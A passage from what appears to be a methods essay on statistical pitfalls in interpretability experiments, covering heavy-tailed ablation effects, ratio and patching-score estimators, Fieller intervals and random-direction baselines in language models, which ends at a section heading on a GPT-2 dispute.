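The effects of changing single weights can be just as uneven. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one of Llama-7B's roughly seven billion weights to zero, and perplexity rose from 5.67 to 1,211. Zeroing the 7,000 largest other weights instead, some of them larger than that one, raised it only to 6.08. This "super weight" creates a massive activation, but restoring that activation with the weight still at zero recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways.

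Subramanian and colleagues confirmed the collapse in five models for which Yu's team had published the positions of super weights. In five others, they zeroed the two largest weights of the same type, with no effect. They conclude that the phenomenon isn't universal. That may be true, but their test doesn't show it, because they chose the weights in the second group by size, whereas Yu's team had searched for spikes in activation. Owen and colleagues found that two models in that second group, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, do collapse when their massive activations are zeroed. These two models therefore have extreme points of failure that evidently can't be found by looking for the largest weights.

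The pattern extends to larger parts. A mixture-of-experts model splits each MLP into many small networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few. According to *What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026), removing two particular experts of the 1,664 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite lowers the average score on nine tasks by 8.9 points more than removing two others from the same layers. In OLMoE, a similar model, removing the most likely candidate had no measurable effect.

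Tokens differ too, because the same push matters most where the prediction is finely balanced. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, and a perturbation shifts the difference between their logits by a small amount δ. Then

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\delta^2.$$

This is 25 times as large at $p = 0.5$ as at $p = 0.99$, and 250 times as large as at $p = 0.999$. If the output measure is whether the answer changes, only tokens whose logits are less than δ apart can change.

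These causes tend to multiply. An effect is roughly the product of the perturbation's size, how strongly later layers amplify it, and how balanced the prediction is. The logarithm of a product is a sum, and sums of many independent terms tend towards a normal distribution, so we might expect effects to be roughly lognormal. The argument is loose because there may be few factors and they may not be independent.

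### The lognormal case

A quantity is lognormal if its natural logarithm follows a normal distribution. Call the standard deviation of the logarithm σ, the spread. With a spread of 2, about two thirds of values lie within a factor of 7.4 of the median in either direction. The mean and its relative standard error, for $n$ independent observations, are given by

$$\frac{\text{mean}}{\text{median}} = e^{\sigma^2/2}, \qquad \frac{\text{standard error}}{\text{mean}} = \sqrt{\frac{e^{\sigma^2}-1}{n}}.$$

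Because σ is squared inside an exponential, a modest increase in spread has drastic consequences.

| Spread σ | Mean divided by median | Share of total in top 5% | Observations for a 10% standard error of the mean | Same, for the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 26% | 170 | 160 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 44% | 850 | 350 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 64% | 5,400 | 630 |
| 2.5 | 22.8 | 80% | 52,000 | 980 |

At a spread of 2, 84% of all effects are smaller than the mean, so the mean does not describe a typical effect. Its standard error is 61% of its value with 145 prompts and 33% with 500. In practice the problem is usually worse, because researchers estimate the standard error from the same sample. If that sample lacks the rare large values, the mean is too low and the error bar is too short.

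Two groups of components can have the same median effect but different means. If one group has a spread of 2 and the other has a spread of 1.5, their means are 7.4 and 3.1 times that median, so the first group's mean effect is 2.4 times the second's. Their typical members respond equally, and the groups differ only in how varied they are. A paper could truthfully describe the first group as "2.4 times as sensitive", but most readers would take this to mean that its typical member responds more strongly.

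### One latent in 240

Real effects seem to have about this much spread. Noël took 300 latents from each of nine Gemma Scope dictionaries, covering two depths and three dictionary sizes. Depending on the dictionary, the largest effect was 33 to 464 times the median, and the top 5% of latents accounted for 36% to 73% of the total effect.

A lognormal distribution with a spread of about 1.3 has a top-5% share of 36%, and the largest value in a sample of 300 is typically about 38 times the median. With a spread of about 2.3, the share is 73% and the largest value is typically about 600 times the median. These figures are near the two ends of the measured ranges, so the lognormal looks like a fair approximation, at least for ablating single latents.

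The clearest example is a comparison of variances. In a sample of 240 latents, the variance of the effects was 42.1 times that of a control group. When Noël removed the latent with the largest effect, the ratio fell to 7.2, so that one latent had supplied about five sixths of the variance. The ratio of medians didn't change.

In the standard jackknife, a researcher recomputes a statistic $n$ times, leaving out a different observation each time, and derives a standard error from how much the results vary. Noël recommends publishing a jackknife curve, which shows how the result changes as latents are removed, instead of the mean or the variance ratio.

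The bootstrap is more common. A computer draws $n$ observations from the sample at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, and recomputes the statistic. It repeats this thousands of times, and the range that contains the middle 95% of the results serves as a confidence interval. The method assumes that drawing from the sample imitates drawing from the population.

Bootstrap resampling imitates fresh sampling poorly when one latent in 240 dominates. That latent is absent from 37% of the resamples, appears once in another 37% and appears at least twice in the rest. The results therefore cluster by how many copies were drawn, and the interval mainly reflects variation in that count. In a control group of about 200 latents, Noël found that the upper end of the bootstrap interval for the 99th percentile was 11.3 times the lower end. Across that interval, the share of trained latents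 above the percentile could be anything from 4.2% to 39.6%.

A bootstrap interval that is too narrow is more dangerous than a wide one, because a wide interval at least shows that the estimate is uncertain. Intervals can be too narrow because the bootstrap never draws a value larger than the largest one in the sample. For a lognormal distribution with a log-scale standard deviation of 2, about 22% of the true mean comes from values larger than the typical maximum of a sample of 240. The problem shrinks with more data if the population's variance is finite. If the variance is infinite, the ordinary bootstrap for the mean fails at any sample size.

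Noël calls the jackknife the honest instrument here. It shows very well when a result depends on one latent, but it can't account for values missing from the sample. For a plain mean, its standard error equals the one from the textbook formula and has the same weaknesses. The jackknife is therefore best used to test how fragile a result is, because the interval it gives isn't trustworthy.

### Alternatives to the mean

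Several summaries limit the influence of extreme values. The median depends only on the middle of the ranking. A trimmed mean discards a fixed percentage of values at each end and averages the rest. A winsorised mean instead replaces those values with the nearest value that trimming would have kept, then averages them all. The Hodges–Lehmann ratio compares two groups by taking the median of all pairwise ratios between them.

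Suppose the effects, in thousandths of a nat, are 2, 4, 6, 10 and 400 in group A and 1, 2, 4, 5 and 8 in group B. Trimming 20% at each end removes the smallest and largest values from each group. The table compares the groups by each method, then repeats the comparison with 40 in place of 400. Its last column applies the same methods to the two lognormal populations with equal medians.

| Summary | A divided by B | With 40 in place of 400 | Lognormal groups, spreads 2 and 1.5 |
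|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 21.1 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Winsorised mean (20%) | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Trimmed mean (20%) | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Median | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Hodges–Lehmann ratio | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

All four alternatives stay the same whether the largest effect is 40 or 400. They give different values because they estimate different things, and the last column shows that the differences aren't just noise from tiny samples. Trimmed and winsorised means of a skewed distribution lie between the median and the mean, at a point that depends on the chosen percentage, so a paper that uses one has to state the percentage. I would be reluctant to use either as the headline number, because it is hard to say what question they answer.

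The Hodges–Lehmann ratio has a clearer meaning, since it is the median ratio between a random member of one group and a random member of the other. It uses more of the data than the median does and tolerates bad values in nearly 30% of each group. It equals the ratio of medians when the two distributions have the same shape on a logarithmic scale, but may not otherwise.

The choice between mean and median can change the sign of a result. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) tests whether deleting certain directions moves a model's prediction towards an intended target, with a positive score meaning that it does. For the Falcon3 model, the median score was +0.169 but the mean was negative, because the score divides by a quantity that is sometimes tiny, which produces a few huge negative values. The median is the better summary here, since those values result from the division and carry little information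 about the model.

### When the mean is the right target

However, the mean is the right estimand when the question is about total damage, as it often is, because only the mean, multiplied by the number of cases, gives the total. Someone who plans to store a model's weights at lower precision needs to know about the one weight whose loss ruins the model. The median effect of deleting a weight from Llama-7B is practically zero, so the median would not reveal this super weight, and a trimmed mean would discard it by design.

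This objection is correct about what to estimate, but the estimate is still unreliable. If the total depends on a few units, it makes more sense to search for them than to measure a random sample of a few hundred. Yu and colleagues find super weights with a single run of the model, by looking for spikes at the input and output of each MLP's last linear map. A study can then list the extreme units and summarise the rest separately. For a claim about typical units, such as "trained latents matter more than random ones", the median or the Hodges–Lehmann ratio is appropriate, and a difference in means is weak evidence.

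Noël argues that the tail is not a property of the population of latents, because only a handful of latents make it up. That seems slightly too strong, since all nine dictionaries had such a handful. Having one looks like a stable feature of these dictionaries, even though we can't determine from a sample of 240 how much it contributes.

Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that a method for computing confidence intervals can't give useful intervals for a mean if it must work for every distribution that has one, with no assumption about the tail. The same holds for hypothesis tests.

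Replacing one in 24,000 effects in any population with an effect 24,000 times the mean roughly doubles the mean. Yet 99% of samples of size 240 contain none of the replacements, so they look exactly like samples from the original population. An interval that is valid for both populations must therefore usually include the doubled mean, even when the sample contains no evidence of it. Since the replacements could be larger still, the interval would have to extend without limit.

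Medians don't have this problem, because changing one value in 24,000 barely moves the median. When 240 independent observations are sorted by size, the interval from the 105th to the 136th value contains the population median about 95% of the time, regardless of the tail's shape.

An interval for the mean therefore requires an assumption about the distribution of effects. If effects are exactly lognormal, a researcher can estimate the mean from the average and variance of their logarithms. At a spread of 2, this takes about 1,200 observations for a 10% standard error, compared with 5,400 for the plain average. But the smaller sample is enough only if the lognormal formula holds in the far tail, where there are almost no data to check it.

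It is safer to assume only a known upper limit. The fall in the correct token's probability can't exceed 1, and neither can the rate of changed answers. For measurements between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees a valid 95% interval of plus or minus 0.088 with 240 independent observations, though this is too wide to be useful if typical effects are around 0.001. KL divergence and loss have no upper limit, so the inequality doesn't apply to them.

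A dictionary with 16,384 latents is a finite population, and for a small model a researcher may be able to ablate every latent instead of a sample. The mean over latents on the chosen texts then needs no confidence interval, and the only remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of texts.

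## Ratios of means, means of ratios and small denominators

A claim such as "three times as sensitive" comes from dividing one set of effects by another, so the ratio can be extreme because the numerator is very large or the denominator is very small. Heavy-tailed effects produce large numerators. Small denominators arise just as easily, because many perturbations barely change the output on many tokens, and dividing by a near-zero effect can give almost any number.

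### Five ways to form a ratio

Suppose an experimenter tests two perturbations, a treatment and a control, on the same $n$ prompts. Let $y_i$ be the treatment's effect on prompt $i$ and $x_i$ the control's effect.

| Summary | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of means | Mean of $y$ divided by mean of $x$ | How much more damage does the treatment do in total? |
| Mean of ratios | Mean of $y_i/x_i$ | What is the average factor, if every prompt counts equally? |
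| Ratio of medians | Median of $y$ divided by median of $x$ | How do the middle effects of the two groups compare? |
| Median of ratios | Median of $y_i/x_i$ | What is the factor on a typical prompt? |
| Geometric mean ratio | Exponential of the mean of $\ln(y_i/x_i)$ | What is the average factor, if doubling and halving cancel? |

The mean and the median of ratios require applying both perturbations to the same prompts. The other three also work for separate groups, such as trained latents and random ones.

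The summaries can differ greatly even on tiny datasets. In case A, the treatment changes the output by 0.012 nats on 99 tokens and by 2.0 nats on the last, while the control changes it by 0.010 nats on each of the 100 tokens. In case B, the treatment has effects of 2 and 1 on two prompts, and the control has 1 and 2. In case C, the treatment has effects of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.1 on three prompts, and the control has 0.001, 0.1 and 0.1.

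| Summary | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of means | 3.2 | 1 | 1.04 |
| Mean of ratios | 3.2 | 1.25 | 4 |
| Ratio of medians | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Median of ratios | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Geometric mean ratio | 1.3 | 1 | 2.2 |

Both 3.2 and 1.2 are correct in case A. The treatment does 3.2 times as much damage in total, but only 1.2 times as much on 99 out of 100 tokens.

Case B shows something odd about the mean of ratios. The treatment averages 25% above the control, because (2 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25. Dividing the other way round also gives 1.25, so each perturbation is on average 25% stronger than the other. This happens because doubling adds 1 to a ratio while halving takes away only 0.5. (The median of ratios also gives 1.25 here, but only because the median of two numbers is their average.)

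In case C the two perturbations have identical effects on two prompts and differ by 0.009 nats on the third, yet the mean of ratios is 4. The ratio of means is a weighted average of the same three ratios:

$$\frac{\sum_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i} = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{y_i}{x_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{x_i}{\sum_j x_j}.$$

The ratio of means gives the tenfold ratio a weight of 0.5%, because its denominator is so small, while the mean of ratios gives it 33%. The geometric mean also weights all prompts equally, but taking logarithms reduces the tenfold ratio's influence without removing it.

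The order of the steps matters for medians too. Noël measured how far the effect of ablating a latent carries forward by dividing the KL divergence one or three tokens later by the KL divergence at the ablated token. Noël took a median for each latent and then a ratio of medians across latents. Pooling the individual observations instead changes the results by factors from 0.97 to 1.35, so no single correction factor converts one version into the other.

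### How a noisy denominator inflates a ratio

Even a ratio of means tends to be too high when its denominator is noisy. Suppose both true means are 1, and the control's sample mean is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. The ratio is then 2 or 0.67, with an average of 1.33.

To get a general formula, write the sample means as $\bar x = X(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\bar y = Y(1+\delta)$, where $X$ and $Y$ are the true means and the relative errors ε and δ average zero. For small ε, $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ is about $1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2$, so

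$$\frac{\bar y}{\bar x} \approx \frac{Y}{X}\,(1 + \delta - \varepsilon - \varepsilon\delta + \varepsilon^2).$$

Over repeated samples δ and ε average out, but the last two terms don't:

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\bar y}{\bar x}\right] \approx \frac{Y}{X}\left[1 + \frac{\mathrm{CV}_x^2}{n} - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)}{n\,XY}\right].$$

$\mathrm{CV}_x$ is the coefficient of variation of the control's effects (their standard deviation divided by their mean). The covariance term reduces the bias when prompts that are sensitive to the control are also sensitive to the treatment. If $y$ is exactly proportional to $x$, the two terms cancel.

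*Ratio Estimation in SIMS Analysis* (Ogliore, Huss and Nagashima, 2011) derives this bias for isotope counts in mass spectrometry, where many people believed that averaging ratios and dividing totals gave the same answer. It also shows that the mean of ratios is biased about as much as a ratio of means from a single observation, so adding more observations doesn't reduce the bias.

Suppose the effects in both conditions are lognormal and independent of each other, and their logarithms have a standard deviation of 1. With 100 prompts, the ratio of means is on average only about 1.7% too high, but the mean of ratios is on average 2.7 times the true ratio of means, regardless of the number of prompts. If the standard deviation is 2, the mean of ratios is on average 55 times the true ratio of means, or 1.5 times if the logarithms of the two effects have a correlation of 0.9.

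The formula for the ratio of means also fails at a spread of 2. With 500 prompts it gives an upward bias of 11%, but the next term in the expansion is six times as large and has the opposite sign.

When the bias matters, Ogliore and colleagues recommend Beale's estimator, which multiplies the ratio of means by a factor that approximately cancels the bias. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, a guide for psychologists and neuroscientists, doubts that such corrections help much in practice. For perturbation experiments, Franz is probably right. The term $\mathrm{CV}_x^2/n$ is the square of the denominator's relative standard error, so a relative standard error of 10% implies a bias of about 1%, and 30% implies about 9%. The bias is usually much smaller than the uncertainty, so giving a good interval is more important than correcting the estimate.

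### Fieller's interval

The statistician E. C. Fieller found a way in the 1940s to give a confidence interval for a ratio of means without ever dividing by the noisy denominator. If ρ is the true ratio, then $\bar y - \rho\bar x$ should be zero apart from sampling error. We can test that for every candidate value of ρ and keep the values that pass:

$$(\bar y - \rho\bar x)^2 \le t^2\left(s_{\bar y}^2 - 2\rho\,s_{\bar x\bar y} + \rho^2 s_{\bar x}^2\right).$$

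Here $s_{\bar x}$ and $s_{\bar y}$ are the standard errors of the two means, $s_{\bar x\bar y}$ is their covariance, and $t$ is about 1.96 for 95% confidence. The inequality is quadratic in ρ, so it is easy to solve.

Suppose the treatment's mean effect is 0.030 nats with a standard error of 0.006, the control's mean effect is 0.010 nats, and the two means are independent. The ratio is 3, and the table shows its 95% interval for three standard errors of the control's mean. The table also includes two common alternatives: the delta method, which treats the ratio as a linear function of the two means, and the log response ratio, which I explain below.

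| Standard error of control mean | Fieller | Delta method | Log response ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.8 to 4.5 | 1.7 to 4.3 | 1.9 to 4.7 |
| 0.004 | 1.4 to 14.2 | 0.4 to 5.6 | 1.2 to 7.2 |
| 0.006 | Above 1.2 or below −16.8 | −0.7 to 6.7 | 0.9 to 10.4 |

The methods roughly agree when the control's mean is estimated precisely. In the last row, the control's 95% interval runs from −0.002 to 0.022. This includes zero, so the true denominator could be arbitrarily small. The true ratio could then be arbitrarily large, so Fieller's interval has no upper limit. KL divergence can't be negative, so for that measure we can ignore negative ratios and conclude that the ratio is at least 1.2. If the numerator is also very noisy, Fieller's method may not exclude any values.

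*A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) suggests that many researchers turn to ad hoc methods mainly because Fieller's regions don't look like normal confidence intervals. But several statisticians have proved that any method that always gives finite limits can miss its stated confidence level by an arbitrarily large amount. An infinite interval is correct when the data can't rule out a denominator of zero.

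Franz gives an example from a published experiment in which the denominator was only just significantly different from zero. Fieller's method gave an upper limit of 498, while every other method Franz applied gave one below 10. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) likewise found in simulations that delta-method intervals can contain the true ratio less often than they should when the denominator's true mean is close to zero.

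Franz's rule of thumb is that the delta method and the ordinary bootstrap are acceptable if the denominator's mean is at least three standard errors from zero. Otherwise a researcher should use Fieller's method or Hwang's bootstrap, which resamples Fieller's test statistic instead of the ratio and works better on skewed data. Fieller's method assumes that the sample means are roughly normally distributed, which may be false for a few hundred heavy-tailed effects.

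Two popular shortcuts did badly in Franz's simulations. One is to compute a ratio for each observation, then report the average ratio with its standard error. With 20 observations, this worked as long as the standard deviation of the individual denominators was below their mean, but with 500 observations it had to be below 3% of the mean, because the interval narrows around a biased value as data accumulate. Trimming the most extreme ratios reduced the scatter but did not remove the bias. The other shortcut is to divide every numerator by the same average denominator and report only the variation in the numerators, which assumes that the denominator has no error. An example is measuring the baseline once and drawing error bars only for the treatment.

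### The log response ratio

The log response ratio is $\ln(\bar y/\bar x)$, the natural logarithm of the ratio of means. Ecologists use it widely to combine studies. Its approximate standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_{\bar y}^2}{\bar y^2} + \frac{s_{\bar x}^2}{\bar x^2} - \frac{2\,s_{\bar x\bar y}}{\bar x\,\bar y}}.$$

For the middle row of the table, the log response ratio is ln 3 = 1.10 with a standard error of 0.45. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and exponentiating the results gives the interval from 1.2 to 7.2.

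Exchanging the two conditions only changes the sign of the log response ratio, so "three times as large" and "a third as large" are equally far from zero. This makes it a good choice for plots and for averaging over models. It differs from the logarithm of the geometric mean ratio, which averages the logarithms of individual effects and is therefore much more sensitive to the smallest ones. It can't be used when either mean is zero or negative, as a mean change in loss can be. Because its interval is always finite, it is unreliable whenever the denominator might be zero.

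### Normalised patching scores

Small denominators cause the most trouble in activation patching. An experimenter runs the model on a clean prompt and a corrupted one, then copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run. The usual score, given for example in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{corrupt}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupt}}},$$

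where $M$ is an output measure such as logit difference. A score of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean behaviour.

Suppose that on one prompt the logit difference is 3 when clean, −1 when corrupted and 1 when patched. Recovery is 2/4, or 50%. On another prompt the values are 1.05, 1.00 and 1.15, so recovery is 0.15/0.05, or 300%. The average of the two scores is 175%, even though corruption hardly changed the logit difference on the second prompt. Dividing the total recovered by the total lost gives 2.15/4.05, or 53%.

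Papers often average the scores anyway. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) computes recovery for each example and then averages. Its denominators average 10 to 13 logits, which is reassuringly large, but a few examples could still have tiny ones. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of how vision-language models read bar charts, also computes a score for each question and doesn't clip it to between 0% and 100%. Leaving scores unclipped is sensible, because clipping a score of 300% to 100% would hide the sign of a problem and still count the prompt as a complete success.

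The problem is worse when the models being compared have different denominators. In *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026) patched models that judge whether two passages have the same author. The models differ in how they turn token vectors into a similarity score, and some produce scores in a narrow range. The denominator, which is the gap between clean and corrupted scores, can then be so small that trivial changes produce very large percentages.

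For their main results, Kulumba and colleagues instead counted how often the patched model still ranked the right passage above the wrong one. This measure can't produce extreme values, but it is coarse. They went back to percentage recovery to follow gradual changes early in training, and they attribute the extreme values in those plots to that metric's instability. They also report the raw change in score, which was about a tenth as large for the model that averages its token vectors as for the models that compare tokens directly. Percentage recovery removes that difference by design, so readers need the raw change as well.

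Control experiments tend to have small denominators. If a control prompt lacks the property under study, corrupting it should change almost nothing, so the difference between the clean and corrupted values, which is the denominator, should be close to zero. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) had this problem with its control, a scrambled version of a token sequence that makes a model switch languages. The paper therefore plots the control in absolute logit differences, which stay flat across layers. The same data plotted as percentages would have shown large, meaningless swings.

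### Loss recovered

A large denominator creates the opposite problem, because it makes poor results look good. Researchers often evaluate a sparse autoencoder by replacing the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them and measuring how much the loss rises. "Loss recovered" compares this rise with the damage from ablating the activations entirely:

$$1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}.$$

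Suppose the loss is 3.0 nats originally, 3.5 with the autoencoder and 12.0 when all the activations at that layer are zero. Loss recovered is then 1 − 0.5/9, or 94%, even though the extra 0.5 nats raises perplexity by 65%, which is severe damage to a language model. The score is high only because zeroing the whole residual stream at a layer destroys the model, which makes the denominator large. If replacing the activations with their mean gave a loss of 7.0, the same autoencoder would score 88% against that baseline.

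The score can also rank autoencoders in the wrong order. Suppose a second autoencoder works on a component whose ablation raises the loss by only 1.0 nat, and inserting the autoencoder raises it by 0.1. That increase is a fifth of the one the first autoencoder causes, but the second scores only 90%. A reader can detect this if the paper gives all three losses instead of only the percentage.

### A positive median and a negative mean

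Small denominators also explain why Falcon3 had a positive median score but a negative mean in *Invariant Atoms*, published in September 2026. The paper learns directions along which a model's activations move when the meaning of a sentence changes. To test them, it takes a sentence and an edited version with a different meaning, removes the learned directions from the edited version's activation, and checks whether the prediction moves back towards the original's. The score is

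$$R = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\text{target},\ \text{after intervention})}{\mathrm{KL}(\text{target},\ \text{before intervention})}.$$

The score can't exceed 1 but has no lower limit, and its denominator is tiny whenever the two sentences already led to nearly the same prediction.

A single pair with a small initial divergence can make the mean score negative. In an invented example, the divergence falls from 1.0 to 0.83 nats on each of 99 pairs of sentences, for a score of 0.17, and rises from 0.002 to 0.1 nats on one more pair, for a score of −49. The mean score is −0.32, and the median is 0.17. One minus the ratio of the mean divergence after the intervention to the mean before it is also 0.17, because the last pair contributes almost nothing to either mean.

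To keep small denominators from distorting the mean, the paper excluded pairs whose starting divergence was in the top or bottom 5%, which left about 450 of 500, but evidently enough small denominators remained to make Falcon3's mean negative. The median rose from 0.010 with one direction to 0.169 with 32, while equally large perturbations along other learned directions had a median of −0.007. These medians support the paper's claim about typical pairs, but they don't show that the intervention is harmless on pairs that were already close together.

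The same paper also reports a score inflated by a small denominator. To compute its selectivity score, the paper divides the learned directions' response to changes of meaning by their response to paraphrases, then averages the ratios. At the layers used for the main results, the scores for the shared directions ranged from 1.05 to 2.05 across seven models. At layer 4 of Gemma-2-9B, the score was 14.03 because the directions hardly responded to paraphrases. The paper rightly does not treat this as evidence of better directions.

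Very small divergences may also be computed inaccurately. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) studied cases where 32-bit arithmetic rounds away the difference between two distributions. If one logit changes by a small amount $h$, the true KL divergence is proportional to $h^2$. With an estimator that averages log-ratios over sampled tokens, rounding can make the expected result proportional to $h$ instead, which is far too large in magnitude when $h$ is tiny. Researchers should check that a small denominator exceeds the rounding error before they divide by it.

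### When a ratio is sound

A ratio is trustworthy when its denominator is well away from zero, the paper shows both raw terms, and the interval allows for error in both. Ahmad and colleagues meet the first two conditions. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the logit margin in favour of correct true/false verdicts was 7.78, with a standard error of 0.11. Giving one neuron the value it has on the opposite statement reduced the margin to 3.67, with a standard error of 0.05. They report that the neuron accounts for 52.7% of the margin. They give no interval for this share, but readers can calculate one of about 1.8 percentage points either way from the raw terms if the errors are independent.

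*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) handles the confidence interval well. It divides the mean gain from an intervention by the mean gain from a reference patch, and recomputes both means in every bootstrap resample. The mean reference gain was positive in every resample, so the denominator never reached zero or changed sign.

Some papers make this check a formal condition. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a ratio only if the interval for its denominator excludes zero, and prints the denominator beside it. This prevents a trivial change from appearing as a large percentage only because the denominator is near zero. A ratio that passes the test can still be imprecise. One of the paper's denominators has an interval from 0.0155 to 0.0376, so uncertainty in the denominator alone can change the ratio by a factor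 of 2.4.

Franz points out that if researchers report ratios only when Fieller's interval is finite, the confidence level among the reported ratios can be arbitrarily low, because this rule selects samples whose denominators happened to be large. A paper that uses the rule should therefore also list the comparisons that failed it, with both raw means for each.

Filtering individual prompts limits the result to the prompts that are kept. Ahmad and colleagues keep only pairs that the unperturbed model gets right, which guarantees a positive margin on every clean run. Their 52.7% therefore describes statements the model judges correctly without perturbation, and the share could differ for the rest.

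A ratio can be the wrong summary even when its denominator is measured reliably. If a treatment's effect is always 0.01 nats larger than the control's, the ratio of treatment to control is 11 where the control's effect is 0.001 nats and 1.1 where it is 0.1 nats. The difference is 0.01 nats in both cases, and reporting it would fully describe how the treatment compares with the control.

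## Random directions as a baseline

Researchers often claim that pushing an activation along a particular direction changes the output more than pushing it along a random one. The random push is the null baseline, since it shows how much the output changes when the direction has no special meaning. But "random" means little until the researcher states which distribution the direction comes from. In GPT-2, changing that distribution removed most of an effect that had puzzled researchers for six months.

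### What "more than random" means

Suppose a push along an SAE latent changes the output by 0.05 nats, and 20 random pushes of the same length change it by 0.01 nats on average. Reporting this as "five times random" leaves out how much the random effects vary. A more informative report would count how many random pushes changed the output by at least 0.05 nats. If none did, the latent ranks first of 21, which would happen one time in 21, or about 5% of the time, if it were just another draw from the same distribution.

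This test shows only that the latent is unusual compared with directions drawn from that distribution. It may be unusual because it is a meaningful unit in the network's computation, or merely because activations vary more along it than along most random directions. Separating these explanations requires random directions that match the tested direction in everything except the property the researcher claims it has.

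### Kinds of random direction

Let $x$ be the activation under study, and let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be activations from unrelated texts. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each entry of the activations varies and which entries vary together. Let $z$, $z_1$ and $z_2$ be artificial activations, drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real ones. The experimenter computes one of the vectors below and scales it to length one.

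| Kind of direction | Vector before scaling | What it has in common with real activations |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | $g$, with independent standard normal entries | Nothing |
| Covariance-matched difference | $z - x$ | Covariance, but it also removes $x$ |
| Covariance-matched mixture | $z_1 - z_2$ | Covariance |
| Real difference | $x_1 - x$ | Real content, but it also removes $x$ |
| Real mixture | $x_1 - x_2$ | Real content |
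| Random-difference | Average of 30 real mixtures | Covariance, and the averaging used for many steering vectors |
| Dictionary | Direction of another latent | Whatever the autoencoder's training favours |

Lee and Heimersheim define the first five kinds. They prefer mixtures because researchers commonly assume that each activation is a constant plus a sum of feature directions, each of which stands for one concept. Subtracting one activation from another then cancels the constant and leaves the features on which the two texts differ. A mixture is therefore made of real feature directions but has no single meaning.

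Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim use random-difference directions as a control for contrastive directions. A contrastive direction is the average difference between activations on matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The control repeats the calculation with randomly paired texts. By the central limit theorem, the average of 30 such differences is approximately normally distributed, so these directions should behave much like covariance-matched mixtures.

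### Why isotropic directions are a weak baseline

An isotropic direction is equally likely to point anywhere. In 768 dimensions, its squared cosine with any fixed direction is 1/768 on average, so the cosine typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.04. A perturbation in an isotropic direction therefore has, on average, only 0.13% of its squared length along the fixed direction.

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) studies a direction linked to declining to answer. It calls isotropic directions a suitable control because their cosines with the abstention direction in Qwen3-4B are about 0 ± 0.02. But isotropic directions would give the same figure with any fixed direction in that model's 2,560 dimensions, since the typical size of the cosine is $1/\sqrt{2560} \approx 0.02$. They are therefore also nearly orthogonal to every other individual direction the model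 uses. If a push along the abstention direction has a larger effect than an isotropic push of the same length, length alone doesn't explain the difference, but a push along another direction the model uses might work as well.

How much this matters depends on how unevenly the network responds. For a small push of length α along $d$, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, use the approximation

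$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha^2\, d^\top F d,$$

where the matrix $F$ (the Fisher information) records how strongly the output responds to each direction. Suppose the response is 100 times as strong along 10 of the 768 dimensions as along the rest, and those 10 hold half the variance of real activations. An isotropic push puts 1.3% of its squared length into them on average, while a covariance-matched push puts in nearly half and has roughly 20 times the effect. A perfectly ordinary combination of activations would then look "20 times as sensitive as random".

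Removing a direction raises the same problem. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) measures how well a model's activations separate texts with a concept from texts without it. Removing the concept's direction reduces the separation by 66.3% on average over 472 combinations of concept and model, while removing a uniformly random direction reduces it by about $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. The paper acknowledges that this baseline measures dimensionality. The ratio of the two reductions is about 500 in a model with 768 dimensions and 2,700 in one with 4,096, even if removing the concept's direction has the same effect in both. The 66.3% is informative, but the ratio mostly reflects the model's width.

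A stricter baseline can reverse the conclusion. In *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained three language models on synthetic medical notes and looked for SAE latents whose suppression made the models less likely to reproduce personal details. For names at layer 8 of the Llama model, the latent they selected had a larger effect than isotropic directions of equal length, but 14 of 20 directions drawn from the SAE's own dictionary had a larger effect than the selected latent. A latent can pass this stricter test, since at layer 16 none of 20 dictionary directions had an effect close to that of the selected latent.

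Studies that remove several directions at once face the same difficulty. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* compares its chosen subspace with a random one of the same rank, meaning the same number of independent directions. A random subspace of rank $k$ holds only about $k/d$ of the activations' squared length, much less than the chosen one. The paper acknowledges that the comparison therefore can't show whether the effect is specific to the chosen directions or would come from removing any directions the model measurably uses. A control that holds the same share of squared length as the chosen subspace would distinguish these explanations, but the paper does not include one.

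### The GPT-2 dispute

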